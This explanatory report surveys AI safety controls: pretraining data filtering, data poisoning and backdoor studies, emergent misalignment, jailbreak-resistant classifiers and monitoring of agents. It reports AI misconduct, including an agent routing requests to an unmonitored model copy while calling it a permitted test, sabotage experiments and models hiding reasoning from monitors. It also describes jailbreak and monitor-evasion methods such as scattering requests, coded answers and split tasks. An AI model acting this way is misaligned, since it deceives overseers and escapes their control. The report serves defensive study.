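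Both methods require pretraining from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for existing models that contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The researchers add new experts, train the model to route text about dangerous topics to them, and then remove them. Finally, they use RMU to remove dangerous knowledge left in the rest of the model.

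On the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, this lowered the WMDP biology score from 83.2% to 32.4%. The score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 82.4% for the original model to 77.2%. Across the three models tested, biology and health subjects accounted for more than half of the MMLU drop. The paper's summary gives an MMLU loss of under 3 points, but that figure compares the model just before and just after the cut.

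Jin and colleagues also report that the removal survives 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, after which the biology score was 42.8%, against 78.3% for RMU. On another model, Intern-S2, the score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%. They fine-tuned with the extra experts still attached and cut them out afterwards. The result is useful for a developer who wants to finish training a model before releasing it, but it gives little evidence of what a stranger could restore by fine-tuning the public version, which never had those experts.

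### The case against filtering

The most immediate objection is that filtering makes models worse at biology that people need, and the evidence supports a mild form of this. Anthropic's study and the work of Jin and colleagues both show that losses concentrate in the subjects closest to the filtered one, which an average over many subjects can hide. A provider should therefore report results for biology and medicine separately. For users with a legitimate need, it could keep an unfiltered version of the model or let a filtered model consult a restricted library.

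Deleting data may also hurt a model's performance more as training budgets grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, when good data is scarce relative to computing power, training without a filter can produce the best language model. The paper studies quality filters, which usually remove far more text than a weapons filter does. I don't expect losing 1% of documents to matter much in general, but losing 8% to a strict word list could.

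Mislabelled data is a more serious problem. Larger models learn more from each example, so a few documents that slip through may be enough to teach them dangerous knowledge. The best solution so far is to confine that knowledge to weights that can be removed. In experiments by Shilov and colleagues, less of the unlabelled dangerous material leaked into the rest of the network as models grew, but those models had only 8 to 64 million parameters.

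Estimates of how much work filtering adds for an attacker also vary widely. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering was more than ten times as resistant to hostile fine-tuning as safeguards added after pretraining. In the Wikipedia experiment, its advantage over RMU was about sevenfold. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, document filtering beat RMU by a factor of only 1.5, while blanking out tokens beat RMU by a factor of 13. The targets and attacks differed, so no single multiple will apply to another model.

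#### Models that look things up or work them out

A model that can search the web may not need to have learned dangerous information in training, because it can look it up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety research, describes this as a limit on every method that works only during training, and the open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* supports this. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model. That argument works for a single fact, but less well when the hard part is understanding twenty papers and combining them, which is where a capable model helps most.

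A better reply, from Rathi and Radford, is that a model without the knowledge has to retrieve it or work it out in writing, which gives the provider's monitors more text to check. But someone running a downloaded copy can paste in the relevant papers without being monitored.

It is still unknown whether a frontier model with a good grasp of general biology could derive the missing facts without outside help if it had a week to reason. These researchers' experiments cannot answer this because the models they trained on filtered data were small and the tests mostly measured recall or how well a model predicts text.

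#### Cyber skills

Filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can remove, while a tendency such as writing abusive text needs no special facts. Models trained on data filtered for toxicity have sometimes been easier to attack.

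Cyber offence fits this division badly because it depends on both specialist facts and general skills. Jin and colleagues cut Qwen3.5's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.2%, close to chance, but those are multiple-choice questions. The abilities that led OpenAI to rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical, such as finding unknown flaws in a browser and writing working exploits, draw heavily on ordinary programming. A filter that removed enough code to prevent this would probably ruin the model's ability to program. The general tests Jin and colleagues used would miss that damage, because they cover knowledge, common sense, arithmetic and following instructions but not programming. Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to separate a dangerous skill from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. For cyber risks, I would treat filtering as a minor control at best.

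#### Whether the results hold at the frontier

So far, filtering has been more effective in larger models. Rathi and Radford found this trend in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues found it up to 5 billion, although they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. Their explanation is that small models mostly learn general language, which a filter does not remove. As models grow, more of their improvement on a subject comes from text about that subject, which the filtered model is not trained on.

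This could still reverse. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) also found that some effects of filtering web text for educational quality reversed between models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters. In addition, the models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained with far less compute than frontier models. Each took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/300 of the level at which the AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk.

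Frontier developers are best placed to settle the matter, but they have published little. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. None had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is a little more specific. It lists duplicates, sexual content and personal data as what its developer filtered, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. A developer that says it "filtered for safety" may therefore not have filtered out anything about weapons. Anyone relying on such a statement should ask for the definition of the target, the share of documents removed, and scores from a matching model trained without the filter.

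## Checking training data for tampering and bad examples

Cleaning training data also means keeping out material that would corrupt the model's behaviour. Filters for dangerous knowledge screen by subject, such as virology, but corrupting material can be about any subject and often looks ordinary.

Attackers plant some bad examples in training data to give the model a behaviour of their choosing, which is called data poisoning. Other bad examples get in by accident. The web contains a lot of text about misbehaving AI, and a faulty grader can reward wrong answers for weeks before anyone notices.

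In Measure 3.1 of the Code, Samwald and colleagues only suggest reviewing training data for poisoning, but in Appendix 4.4 they list tampering checks among the protections against insiders. A provider that skips these checks must reduce the risk of sabotage another way. They also count models as possible insiders, so a provider whose AI agents prepare training data must consider that an agent might tamper with it.

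### How few documents an attacker needs

Attackers often poison training data to create a backdoor, meaning the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as an odd string of characters, appears in its input. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is more text than an attacker could plausibly control.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other groups, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. They planted a harmless behaviour, in which the model wrote gibberish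 after a trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. The pattern also held in fine-tuning. When the team taught a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, using 100 times as much clean data made little difference.

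Anthropic stresses that these backdoors were simple and their effects low-stakes. The study did not establish how many documents a more complex behaviour would need, or whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive later fine-tuning. The researchers put the documents into the dataset themselves, so they did not measure how many planted web pages would get past a provider's collection and filtering.

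### Why reading a sample won't find them

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, out of 260 billion for the largest model. That is 0.00016%, or one token in roughly 620,000.

If the average document is 1,000 tokens long, the corpus has about 260 million documents, of which 250, or about one in a million, are poisoned. A reviewer who reads *n* random documents will come across at least one poisoned document with probability 1 − (1 − 250/260,000,000)^*n*. For 10,000 documents, that is about 1%. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to read about 3.1 million documents, which would take about 26 years of full-time work at a minute each. The reviewer would also have to recognise that the document was poisoned.

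If 250 documents were also enough to poison a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the sample would have to contain about 120 million documents. Sampling works well for estimating how common spam is, but finding poisoned documents this rare requires a program that scans the whole corpus.

### Whether poison survives later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether backdoors persist after further training. They poisoned only the pretraining data of three small models, then used clean data to train each one as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's program.

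Researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, using a trigger that could appear in ordinary work. They counted the attack as successful on a test prompt if the agent ran the attacker's chosen program at least once in 32 tries. The success rate was 13% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. With a rarer trigger, the rate on the largest model was only 10.5%. Without the trigger, the agents almost never misbehaved and scored about as well as clean models on capability tests, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the poisoning.

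That dose was 100 million tokens, over 200 times what Souly and colleagues used. But the attack still had some success on the largest model at 0.0005%, about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the earlier study.

By contrast, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that text planted in public discussions made models favour one name over another, and that larger models kept less of this shift after fine-tuning. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%.

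These results may be compatible. Fine-tuning trains a model on many ordinary questions, which could remove a general bias. Clean data does not contain the attacker's trigger, so training on it may never correct how the model responds to that trigger. If so, later training protects least against attackers who deliberately plant a trigger.

### Bad examples nobody planted

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied how text about AI in the pretraining data affects models with 6.9 billion parameters. They gave each model thousands of scenarios involving an AI and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI lowered this to 31% and required replacing about 9% of the pretraining data.

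Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AIs, about 1% of the data, raised the figure to 51%, while adding a similar amount about well-behaved AIs cut it to 9%. The harm from the bad documents did not extend to a second set of questions, and after post-training the model trained on them did better than the ordinary one, while the benefit of the good documents lasted. For this kind of contamination, adding good examples seems more useful than deleting bad ones, though multiple-choice answers are only a rough guide to what a model would do as an agent.

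Flawed reward data can do more damage. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts and training favours whatever scores well, so the model learns the grader's mistakes. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues deliberately rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for insecure code or for wrong advice on health, law or car maintenance. In many cases, the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In a separate test, models that learned to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not malicious in general. People can find flaws in a grader by checking high-scoring attempts, because a model that has found a way to cheat will usually use it often.

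#### Unfaithful reasoning

The Code's example of data to filter is unfaithful chain-of-thought traces, meaning written reasoning that does not reflect how a model reached its answer. A model trained on them may learn to write plausible reasoning that hides what drives its decisions. This would weaken any monitoring based on that reasoning, including OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra.

The Code does not explain how to recognise an unfaithful reasoning trace. A provider can change a step in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or put a hint in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions using it. Neither test is conclusive, since a model may reach the same answer in another way.

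If developers delete every trace in which a model admits to bad behaviour, the next model may learn to leave out such admissions. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, models rewarded for wrong answers sometimes wrote that they were playing a "bad boy" character, which helped the researchers understand what had gone wrong. Training on examples of bad behaviour can also make future cases harder to identify. Samwald and colleagues give this as an example of a limitation that a provider should state in its Model Report.

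### How narrow bad data spreads

Wang and colleagues, following up a discovery by Betley and colleagues, found that training a model on bad advice about car repair can change its behaviour far beyond cars, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in a single field. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. A filter that looks for harmful subjects would not catch most bad advice about car repair.

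The problem appeared in every field the team tried. Subtle errors caused slightly more of it than obvious ones did, and they are also harder for reviewers to spot.

The effect appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong, but insecure code produced it only at 75%. A reviewer who knew the subject well enough to recognise a wrong answer would catch contamination on that scale in a modest random sample. Inside the model, a signal associated with toxic characters rose when only 5% of the data was bad, before behavioural tests found anything. Fine-tuning on just 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the effect.

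Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones, because they are the most likely to give such answers. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the cause is still in dispute.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning models on human-written web pages about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same pages did. In the one model studied in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more topics made the misalignment worse. So a provider should check synthetic fine-tuning data most carefully,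 and should not assume that bad examples do less harm when they are spread over many topics.

### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

Training data can pass a trait from one model to another even when it contains no errors to find. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model that has been told to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers starts to prefer cats too. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that this effect was fragile in open-weight models. It depended on the settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it trains only a small add-on to the model. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights, and usually weakened or disappeared when they changed its standing instructions.

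Even ordinary text can pass a model's hidden preference on to models trained on it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model with a hidden preference, such as admiration for Ronald Reagan, write short answers to everyday questions. They removed every answer in which they could detect the preference, but student models from other model families still picked it up when trained on the remaining answers.

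The team then tried 11 defences on the data, and none reliably stopped the transfer. They even told a language model exactly how the attack worked and asked it to find the poisoned examples, but it caught fewer than 6% of them. After that filtering, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan as its favourite 64% of the time, compared with 80% when the team removed examples at random. Having another model rewrite every answer lowered the figure only to 60%.

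In the main experiments, however, the teacher wrote the whole dataset. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number, which is the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. The main danger is therefore a large dataset written by one compromised model, and a provider can guard against that by knowing which model wrote its data.

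### What a provider can do

The first step is to record each document's provenance, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since. For a web page, the record should include the address, the collection date and a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. For synthetic data, the record should also include the model that generated the text and the instructions it was given. The UK's cyber security code, as summarised in AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), has similar provisions for developers to document their data and protect its integrity.

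The provider should restrict who can alter a dataset. Few people and programs need that access, and a second person should approve each change. Along with staff vetting, these controls guard against insiders and stolen accounts, but not against web pages that were already poisoned when the provider collected them.

Deduplication removes repeated copies, which makes it harder for an attacker to plant enough poisoned documents by copying one page. The attacker can get around it by varying the text. Anomaly scans can look for a strange string that recurs in unrelated documents, or for a website that suddenly supplies far more text than before. These scans work well on crude attacks. In a test by Draganov and colleagues, a simple check of word frequencies caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset with no false alarms.

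In case poisoned data gets through, the provider should keep old versions of its datasets and model, and record which data each saved model was trained on. It can then go back to a version from before the poisoning. Retraining from scratch is expensive. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 GPU-hours to train each of their models, which were small. Further training on clean data costs less. It slowly weakened a backdoor in one experiment by Souly and colleagues, but the backdoors that Hu and colleagues studied survived it.

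#### Testing for hidden triggers

The last step is to test the trained model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then searches them for likely triggers. The scanner worked on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It requires access to the model's weights, which a provider has. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

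This approach relies on the model's output containing some sign of the backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers let a model with a hidden behaviour write freely 512 times, and only one of the outputs was related to that behaviour.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases on two small models, without running the models. The method's success fell to zero against an attacker who adapted to it, but that attacker controlled how the model was trained. Someone who only plants web pages lacks that control. The method is therefore more promising for a provider checking its own model than for a company checking one it downloaded, although Khilar tested only backdoors added in fine-tuning, not pretraining.

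### Evidence to ask for

| Control | What a reviewer should ask for |
|---|---|
| Provenance | The share of tokens with a complete record, separately for web and synthetic data, and the full history of some documents the reviewer picks |
| Write access | A list of the people, programs and AI agents that can change the data, and the log of changes |
| Deduplication and scans | The share of the corpus covered, and the detection rate on poison that the provider planted itself |
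| Rollback | The result of a drill in which staff had to find every saved model that had trained on a chosen file |
| Trigger tests | Results on models with known backdoors that the testers had not been told about |
| Reward data and reasoning traces | Error rates from a sample that subject experts checked |

The detection rate on planted poison is the most useful of these. One team can add as few as 250 harmless poisoned documents to a copy of the dataset, and another can try to find them. Without such a test, a scan may come back clean only because the scanner cannot detect the poison.

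## Monitoring and blocking inputs and outputs

Controls on training data apply before a model has any users. After release, the provider has to catch harmful requests and answers as they happen, without delaying or blocking other users. Large providers use a series of checks, starting with ones that need few resources and cover all traffic. More resource-intensive checks cover only what the earlier ones flag.

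### The checks in order

The first check is the model's training. During fine-tuning, the developer rewards the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones that look similar. For Astra, OpenAI also used adversarial training, in which other AI models write attacks and Astra learns to resist them. Refusals add almost nothing to running costs, but they depend on the same model the attacker is trying to manipulate.

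Next, a classifier that uses little compute checks every request together with the answer so far. It only has to filter out clearly harmless exchanges, so its threshold for flagging can be low. OpenAI's classifier detects whether the conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity at all, while Anthropic's detects signs of a jailbreak.

An activation probe can do this first check with very little computation, because it reuses signals the model has already computed. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion,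 some 20,000 times as many. But each model's internal signals are different, so the provider has to train a new probe for each one.

A stronger classifier, usually a fine-tuned language model, then examines whatever the first check flagged. OpenAI's version, which it calls a safety reasoner, identifies which part of a list of threats an answer falls under, if any, and blocks high-risk answers.

The provider also has to decide what happens after a flag:

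- **Block:** the system refuses the request or cuts off the answer.
- **Pause:** the text stops while another check runs, and resumes if that check finds nothing wrong.
- **Switch to a weaker model:** with GPT-5.6, users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.
- **Send to review:** an automated system, and sometimes a person, looks at the account more closely.

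A provider should be more certain before it takes more drastic action, because a mistaken ban can make users lose their work, while a mistaken pause only delays them for a moment.

### Why rare harms need two stages

Seriously harmful requests are so rare that even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are seriously harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It then raises 95 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real.

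If a second classifier sees only the flagged requests and keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 90 true alarms and 1,000 false ones remain, so one alarm in 12 is real. At ten minutes per alarm, human review would take about 2,100 full-time reviewers with the first classifier alone and 23 with both. The second classifier would miss five more requests, in addition to the five that the first missed.

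The 1% in this example is optimistic because the harmless requests that reach the second stage already looked harmful to the first, which makes them harder to clear than ordinary traffic. If the second classifier kept 10% of the false alarms instead, 10,000 would remain. A provider should therefore test the second classifier on requests that the first one flagged.

Actual systems set the first stage much looser than 0.1%. The system Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage and refused 0.05% overall. At 100 million requests a day, that would mean 5.5 million second checks and 50,000 refusals. If only 100 of the requests were seriously harmful, at least 499 of every 500 refusals would block requests that were not seriously harmful.

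### Checking an answer while the model writes it

A classifier scores the answer every few tokens as the model produces it, and stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. Checking the request alone would miss harmless-looking requests that lead to harmful answers. Chat products show text immediately, so a check on the finished answer would come after the user had read it, and holding back the whole answer to check it first would make everyone wait.

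Blocking outputs with a classifier works only if the software stops the output as soon as the classifier flags it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a software error let through up to 128 more tokens, roughly a paragraph.

Training a classifier to judge unfinished text is awkward because each training label covers a whole exchange. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions, ordinary training would push the classifier towards a 50% probability of harm for that paragraph.

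Cunningham and colleagues solved this for their probe in two steps. They first averaged its raw score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm. They then weighted the error at each position *t* by

*w_t* = exp(*z_t*) / Σ_s exp(*z_s*),

where *z_t* is the averaged score at that position and the sum runs over all positions in the exchange. A high score means that the probe expects harm. Positions with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can treat a harmless opening as harmless even if the answer later turns dangerous. A confident false alarm gets a large weight and a heavy penalty, as it should when one flag ends the whole answer. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the probe did nearly as well as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

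### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and prohibited content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training wrote example requests and answers for each category. The team then translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples, and used them to train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. To cover a new threat, the provider edits the list and generates new training data.

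The team offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get a prototype to answer ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). No submission got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. The team then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks. It blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's refusals alone. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak and the low rate of false refusals are therefore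 results from different systems.

#### The 2026 version

Further testing showed that attackers could exploit the use of separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. They could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or have the model answer in coded language that makes sense only alongside the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. This was more robust but used 50% more compute, so they added a less compute-intensive classifier to screen exchanges first. In the final system, a probe does this screening, and the probe and a stronger classifier together judge the exchanges it flags.

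| System | Computing cost (previous version = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

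A jailbreak counted as "serious" if it got usable answers to more than five of the eight target questions. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and none got answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The reduction in computing is large and convincing, with the final system needing about one fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. But these figures are relative to the older classifiers, so the 3.5 in the table is not comparable with the 23.7% that the 2025 version added to the computing needed to run the model.

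The evidence that the final system is more robust is weaker, because it is based on a single jailbreak. At the first system's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

The final system's false refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% in the table. Anthropic's comparison with the 0.38% of 2025 shows a larger fall, but the 2025 figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations and a different set of rules. The two middle systems refused less than the final one.

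More generally, the probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes. Combining them worked better than combining two separate classifiers, even though all were trained on similar examples.

### OpenAI's stack for GPT-5.6 and Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. Topic classifiers scan every conversation, and the safety reasoner examines what they flag. For the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which pause the answer when the model's internal signals suggest that harmful text is coming. OpenAI trains the models' biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to share a weakness.

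OpenAI reports that the full monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content and 80.6% of high-risk cyber content on a deliberately difficult test set. These figures are hard to judge without a false-positive rate, which OpenAI does not report, because any monitor can catch more by flagging more. The gap between the two subjects still shows that cyber requests are harder to sort, probably because attackers and defenders do much of the same work.

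With Astra, OpenAI put more effort into the model's own refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the most severe biology jailbreaks, the refusal rate rose from 10.3% to 98.2%.

These figures are for the models without classifiers, so they don't show the share of attacks that would succeed against the finished product. The comparison also favours Astra, because OpenAI generated the prompts with AI attackers that it had told to break earlier models. Half the prompts did come from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which is some evidence that Astra can resist more than the attacks it was trained on. Even so, 8.5% of the cyber prompts got past Astra's refusals, and the outer layers have to stop those.

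OpenAI can also apply stricter controls to accounts it considers higher risk. For these accounts, Astra refuses most dual-use cyber work (work useful for both attack and defence), and the monitors check more of the user's history.

### Stopping the model's own unauthorised actions

The checks above look for users who want something harmful. Astra can also do harm that nobody requested, so OpenAI runs a second set of monitors on Astra's work as an agent. They compare the model's written reasoning and actions with the user's request, looking for signs such as unauthorised access to sensitive data or unrequested destructive changes.

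When a monitor detects a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the task. In some products, the user can then read an explanation and choose to continue. API tasks cannot resume once the monitor stops them. Some API requests contain nothing that links them to earlier requests. For these, the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause the work automatically.

OpenAI says this monitoring has a "significant compute cost". The monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step in advance. OpenAI acknowledges that a harmful action can therefore happen before the monitor intervenes, and that the monitor may miss some misbehaviour altogether.

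A safeguard's coverage matters as much as its accuracy. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards it had in place for customers at the time of the break-in at Hugging Face would have prevented it. If so, the safeguards existed but did not cover OpenAI's internal tests.

#### How far to trust the model's written reasoning

In one test, OpenAI told Astra to do a coding job while secretly sabotaging the company's systems. Monitors that could see Astra's actions caught far more of the sabotage than those that saw only its reasoning. In AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors that saw only actions were much less reliable than those that read the reasoning. A provider should therefore give its monitors both the actions and the reasoning.

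A sensitive monitor with access to everything caught almost all of the sabotage. OpenAI's production system, which has to rank alerts by urgency, sometimes did not give an attempt the top priority needed to page the security team. In one case, Astra sent requests to an unmonitored copy of a model and presented this as a small, permitted test within its real work. A more specialised monitor had access to the whole record but did not rate it suspicious enough to flag.

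Written reasoning is also becoming less dependable. In a separate test, OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of around 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can control its reasoning to this degree may also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text.

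Monitors that read a model's internal signals could help because they don't depend on what the model writes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says this work has become more urgent at Anthropic because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but its interpretability team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

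That judgement is consistent with the good results for activation probes. A probe for weapons content detects a known subject, and its developers can generate as many examples as they need. Hidden bad intent, however, can take forms that nobody has labelled, and confirmed examples are scarce. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) makes a similar point about monitoring in general, saying that many techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

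### Split tasks and determined attackers

A filter that checks one exchange at a time can miss a harmful project that a user has split into innocent parts. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who spread permissible steps over several sessions, accounts and products. Giving the monitor more of the conversation helps with the simplest cases, but catching the rest requires detecting patterns across conversations and accounts.

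Providers are somewhat reassured that a serious attack would need many answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project of many steps, in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a project has ten steps, all independent and essential, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

This argument fails for a universal jailbreak, because an attacker who gets one answer can probably get the others too. Both companies therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks and worry less about an isolated harmful answer.

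Jailbreaks can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks that disguised both the request and the answer. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. But this protection is unreliable. With blocking switched off, the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on a cyber benchmark only from 83.6% to 83.0%. With blocking on, the attack at first succeeded on 10% of tasks, and OpenAI's fixes reduced that to zero.

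Fixing one weakness does not prevent attacks through others. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6 before launch, often within hours, although it had more information about the safeguards than an outside attacker would. With substantial effort, experts using automated tools also found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's version with two classifiers in sequence, which no participant in the reward programme had fully broken. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company had an automated system at least as good at finding such weaknesses as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses first, but a provider should assume that a well-funded attacker will eventually get through.

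### Blocked scientists and defenders

The average rate of false refusals can be low even when the rate is high among the people who most need the model. Someone who asks for recipes and travel tips will rarely trigger a weapons filter, while a virologist may trigger it every day. In the 2025 tests by Sharma and colleagues, false refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic.

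SecureBio, an outside evaluator, found the same tension in Astra. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless ones, up from 1% for Sol.

Cybersecurity requests are even harder to screen, because a defender may need a working exploit to find out whether a flaw is serious, and an attacker may ask for the same exploit in the same words. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models, and OpenAI accepted that they would hinder some legitimate users. On a test of writing demonstration exploits, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's looser settings for approved defenders. For authorised simulated attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

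A better text classifier cannot distinguish a defender from an attacker when both send the same text. The provider has to find out who is asking and whether they have permission to test the system. Without that check, the provider has to either block many defenders or help some attackers.

### The cost of waiting

Every check that must finish before the user sees a response adds delay. Probes add very little. A stronger classifier adds more, but only for the small share of traffic that reaches it.

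If a check takes two seconds and an agent takes 500 actions, approving each action in advance adds nearly 17 minutes. Checking in parallel avoids the wait but allows some harmful actions to finish before the check does. OpenAI chose parallel monitoring for Astra and still warned that its safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A compromise is to make the agent wait only before actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or sending it outside the company, and to monitor everything else in parallel.

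## Watching performance, misuse and incidents after release

A provider can detect some problems only by comparing many conversations over days or weeks. For example, an update may have made the model too flattering, or a propaganda team may be sending it requests that each look like ordinary office work. Finding such problems takes longer than blocking a request, and much of the work depends on people.

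### Performance and behaviour

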